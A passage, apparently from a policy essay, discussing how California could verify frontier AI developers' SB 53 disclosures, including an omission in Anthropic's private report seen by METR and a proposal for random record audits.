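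The complaints about OpenAI came from people who compared published documents. That method could not have revealed the omission in Anthropic's August report, because the contradicting sentence was in a private version. If METR had not been invited to read that version, the Attorney General would have had no particular reason to ask about it. Even with both versions, an SB 53 case looks weak because Anthropic's central estimate was below two, METR agreed that the risk was low, and the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

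The best argument against a systematic check is that it may give less certainty than it appears to. METR's specialists had eleven weeks of access and still could not say whether the speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 3. Cal OES would have more trouble. An annual audit could also become a routine in which a friendly firm approves the paperwork.

But many of the statements that SB 53 requires are much simpler than an estimate of research speed, such as whether a developer ran the tests it listed and whether outside assessors took part as described. Each year, an official could choose a few such statements at random and ask to see the underlying records, on the company's premises if they were sensitive. Nuclear inspectors caught North Korea's false account during routine work that began within weeks of its declaration, before anyone had lodged a complaint. The critics seem right on this point, since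 California already has the written statements and checking a sample against the records would cost little compared with what developers spend on producing them. This check would miss a company that had never told the state it was a frontier developer. Finding such a company would require chip and electricity records, which California doesn't collect.
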